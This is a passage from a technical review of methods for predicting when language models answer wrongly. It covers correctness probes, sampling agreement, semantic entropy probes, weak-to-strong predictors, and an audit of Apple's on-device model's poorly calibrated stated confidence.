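The main experiments by Xi and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues each used 10,000 answers to train a probe. Drawing ten samples per question instead of one generates that many extra answers after about 1,100 questions, so the two methods take equal computation at that point if the answers are equally long. A busy service would handle 1,100 questions quickly, but a small internal tool might never handle that many.

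Grading the answers is additional work. At 30 seconds per answer, a person would need about 83 hours to grade 10,000 answers. Automatic grading is much faster, but it can make the labels unreliable. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested four detectors on two small models, using an automatic grader that compares the words in each answer with reference answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the grader marked about 60% of answers as correct, which they consider implausibly high. The detectors' AUROCs on TruthfulQA were only 0.46 to 0.59.

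A probe also needs checking when the model changes, because it is fitted to the hidden states of one version. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, updated the models and applied the old probes unchanged. Quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in 2% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning did so in 43% of cases, and in 54% when combined with quantization.

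Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, so the information had mostly moved rather than disappeared. In a smaller set of tests, realigning the hidden states, which needs no labels, repaired all 111 cases that needed repair. But these probes detected things like harmful requests and personal data, not wrong answers, and the rate of large drops ranged from 8% to 57% across the four kinds of probe, so it's hard to say how an error probe would fare. In *Grounding Probes*, an accidental mismatch in numerical precision between training and use also lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

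Moving to a different model usually means training a new probe. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to avoid this with shared reference examples, called anchors. They ran every model on the same 300 maths problems. They then described each new example by the angles between its hidden states, joined across all layers, and those for the anchors:

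angle(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (|u| |v|))

This gives 300 numbers per example whatever the model's size, so a probe trained on one model can run on another. The researchers used this method to predict whether a solution to a maths problem would be correct, given its first 128 tokens. Transferred probes had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.779 for ordinary probes trained on each model's own labels.

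On GPT-OSS-20B, however, the transferred probe scored 0.524, while one trained on that model's own labels reached about 0.785. A user would need some graded answers from the new model to check whether the transfer had worked, but far fewer than they would need to train a new probe.

### An audit of Apple's on-device model

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, August 2026) provides the best evidence from a deployed system. It audits the on-device language model that Apple makes available to app developers, which has about 3 billion parameters. The audit used the public API, which exposes neither token probabilities nor hidden states.

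On factual questions, the stated confidence of Apple's model averaged 98.8%. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.70, which implies an accuracy of about 29%. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.47, so it didn't help find the errors. Three open models of similar size had similar AUROCs, between 0.47 and 0.52.

The researchers then checked whether users could spot confident mistakes from the text. A classifier given 15 visible features, including length, readability and hedging, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.55. Finally, they compared four scores that each need a single response against agreement among five sampled responses, using trivia questions and grade-school maths problems (GSM8K).

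| Signal | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Hedging relative to checking in the reasoning | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Both of these combined | 0.555 | 0.598 |
| Response length | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Agreement was the only score that worked well on both tasks. Pandey and colleagues report that it beat the best single-response score by 0.194 on trivia and 0.108 on maths.

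They also made the model withhold its answer when the samples disagreed too much. On 103 factual questions, this raised the accuracy of the answers it gave from 43% to 83%, but the model answered only 28% of the questions. The rule withheld about 54 of the 59 wrong answers and 20 of the 44 right ones. That trade-off could be worthwhile for medical questions but not for a quiz app.

On 76 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist, the same rule cut the rate of confident made-up answers from 75% to 3%. A model that refused every question would have scored 0%, so this result alone is weak evidence that the rule is useful.

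Without hidden states, the audit can't show why the model's stated confidence is uninformative. The hidden states may contain no information about which answers are wrong, or they may contain information that doesn't affect the stated confidence. Either would give an AUROC near 0.5. Testing whether a probe would beat agreement among samples also requires access to the hidden states. Linear probes have done much better than stated confidence on other small models, so one might match five-sample agreement on Apple's model while using much less battery.

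The audit didn't include asking the model in a second message whether its answer is right, which any developer can do. The researchers also didn't record the version of the model or operating system, so if a later audit gets different results, it will be hard to tell whether an update was responsible.

It isn't clear whether agreement would also be the best predictor on other small models. Mittal and Mittal tested Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, both compressed to 4 bits, on 200 trivia questions each. They report that the ranking of four detectors reversed between the two models, with a rank correlation of −0.80. But with only four detectors, a correlation that low would occur by chance one time in six. The grader also marked only 12 of Llama's answers and 5 of Qwen's as correct, so the AUROCs are very imprecise. On Qwen, a score based on token probabilities had about the same AUROC as semantic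 entropy (0.887 compared with 0.892) and needed no extra samples. That comparison would be worth retesting with more correct answers.

### Predicting agreement without sampling

A host with access to hidden states can do the sampling during training instead of for every new question. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each training question, labelled the question as having high or low semantic entropy, and trained a logistic regression to predict that label from a single hidden state. This method needs no graded answers and avoids generating five to ten times as much text for each new question.

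On familiar datasets, these probes predicted errors about as well as probes trained on correctness. On unfamiliar datasets, they outperformed the correctness probes by an average of 0.022 to 0.105 AUROC, depending on the model and answer length, but did worse than sampling. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, whereas a correctness probe may learn which topics in its training set the model gets wrong.

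The labels miss the same errors as sampling does, because a question gets the "low" label when the model repeats one wrong answer every time.

Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) later compared the two kinds of probe on seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*. They also tested their own method, which predicts the whole distribution of meanings the model's answers would have. All three methods used a hidden state from the end of the question.

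| Method | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, MMLU | Samples per new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.804 | 0.663 | 32 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.759 | 0.628 | 0 |
| Correctness probe | 0.771 | 0.679 | 0 |
| Semantic self-distillation | 0.708 | 0.623 | 0 |

The correctness probe did slightly better than the semantic entropy probe on both sets, so there is little reason to use the semantic entropy probe if graded answers to similar questions are available. The new method was very good at detecting an answer that belonged to a different question (AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.99), but its score for a particular answer barely separated right answers from wrong ones (0.52 to 0.62). Its training set took 128,000 sampled answers, 32 for each of 4,000 questions. Including those, it would need fewer generated answers than drawing ten samples per question only after about 14,000 questions.

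### Using another model to predict errors

People who can't see a closed model's hidden states can use an open model's instead. An early version of this idea used token probabilities. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, found that probabilities from a different, often weaker model predicted GPT-4's errors better than GPT-4's own stated confidence did on 9 of 12 datasets. Combining the two predicted errors even better.

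Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, ran each question through a weaker open model and trained a small probe on the resulting vectors to predict whether a stronger model would answer correctly. With Llama-3-8B as the weaker model, the AUROC was 0.834 on TriviaQA and 0.643 on MMLU. A larger predictor was not necessarily better, and its size mattered less than how well its question vectors matched the pattern of the stronger model's successes.

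This approach probably works because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, as Ashuach and colleagues found with open models. Like other question-only probes, it can't help choose between answers to the same question. Training it also requires graded answers from the stronger model, and it transfers poorly between datasets. Zhu and colleagues recommend it only for questions like those it was trained on.

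Other methods let the second model read the answer too. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trained one model on graded responses from seven language models. That model had an AUROC of 0.862 on new responses from those seven and also worked on thirteen models it hadn't seen.

*Grounding Probes* addresses a narrower question, whether an answer is supported by the documents supplied with it. Leaving one of six answer-writing models out of training changed AUROC by no more than about 0.02. The probe also did much better than asking the second model for a verdict, which gave AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728, but that comparison used a single untuned prompt. The probe's AUROC was 0.770 to 0.838 on summaries from the dataset used in training and fell to 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries from another dataset.

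Predictors that take the answer as input therefore seem to generalize better to a new model than to a new kind of question. If so, for a customer who trains one, changes in what users ask are a bigger risk than the provider's next model update.

### Choosing a signal

API users should probably start with stated confidence, since it adds only about ten tokens. It worked very well for DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 on trivia but was useless for Apple's model, so users need to test it on their own questions. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, they could distinguish an AUROC of 0.7 from 0.5 fairly reliably. If stated confidence fails, about five samples are affordable for short answers, but one extra sample is a more realistic start for long reasoning traces. A probe on an open model makes sense only for users with a steady stream of similar questions and thousands of graded answers.

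People who host open-weight models can use a correctness probe with almost no extra computation per answer, as long as they have labels for the kinds of questions their users ask. They should first compare it with token log-probability, which also takes almost no extra computation and needs no labels. Without labels, a semantic entropy probe is a reasonable substitute. They should retest the probe whenever they fine-tune the model. Sampling is still worth the extra computation when the aim is to pick the best answer, because probes often do no better than majority voting at that.

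**Model developers** can use any of these methods, and they often already have much of the training data. Phillips and colleagues note that reinforcement learning already samples many answers per prompt, and grades them when the reward is for correctness. A developer can use these graded answers to train a probe for each new version or to teach the model to state better confidence. It could also return the probe's score with every API response, which would give customers a signal from the hidden states without exposing them.
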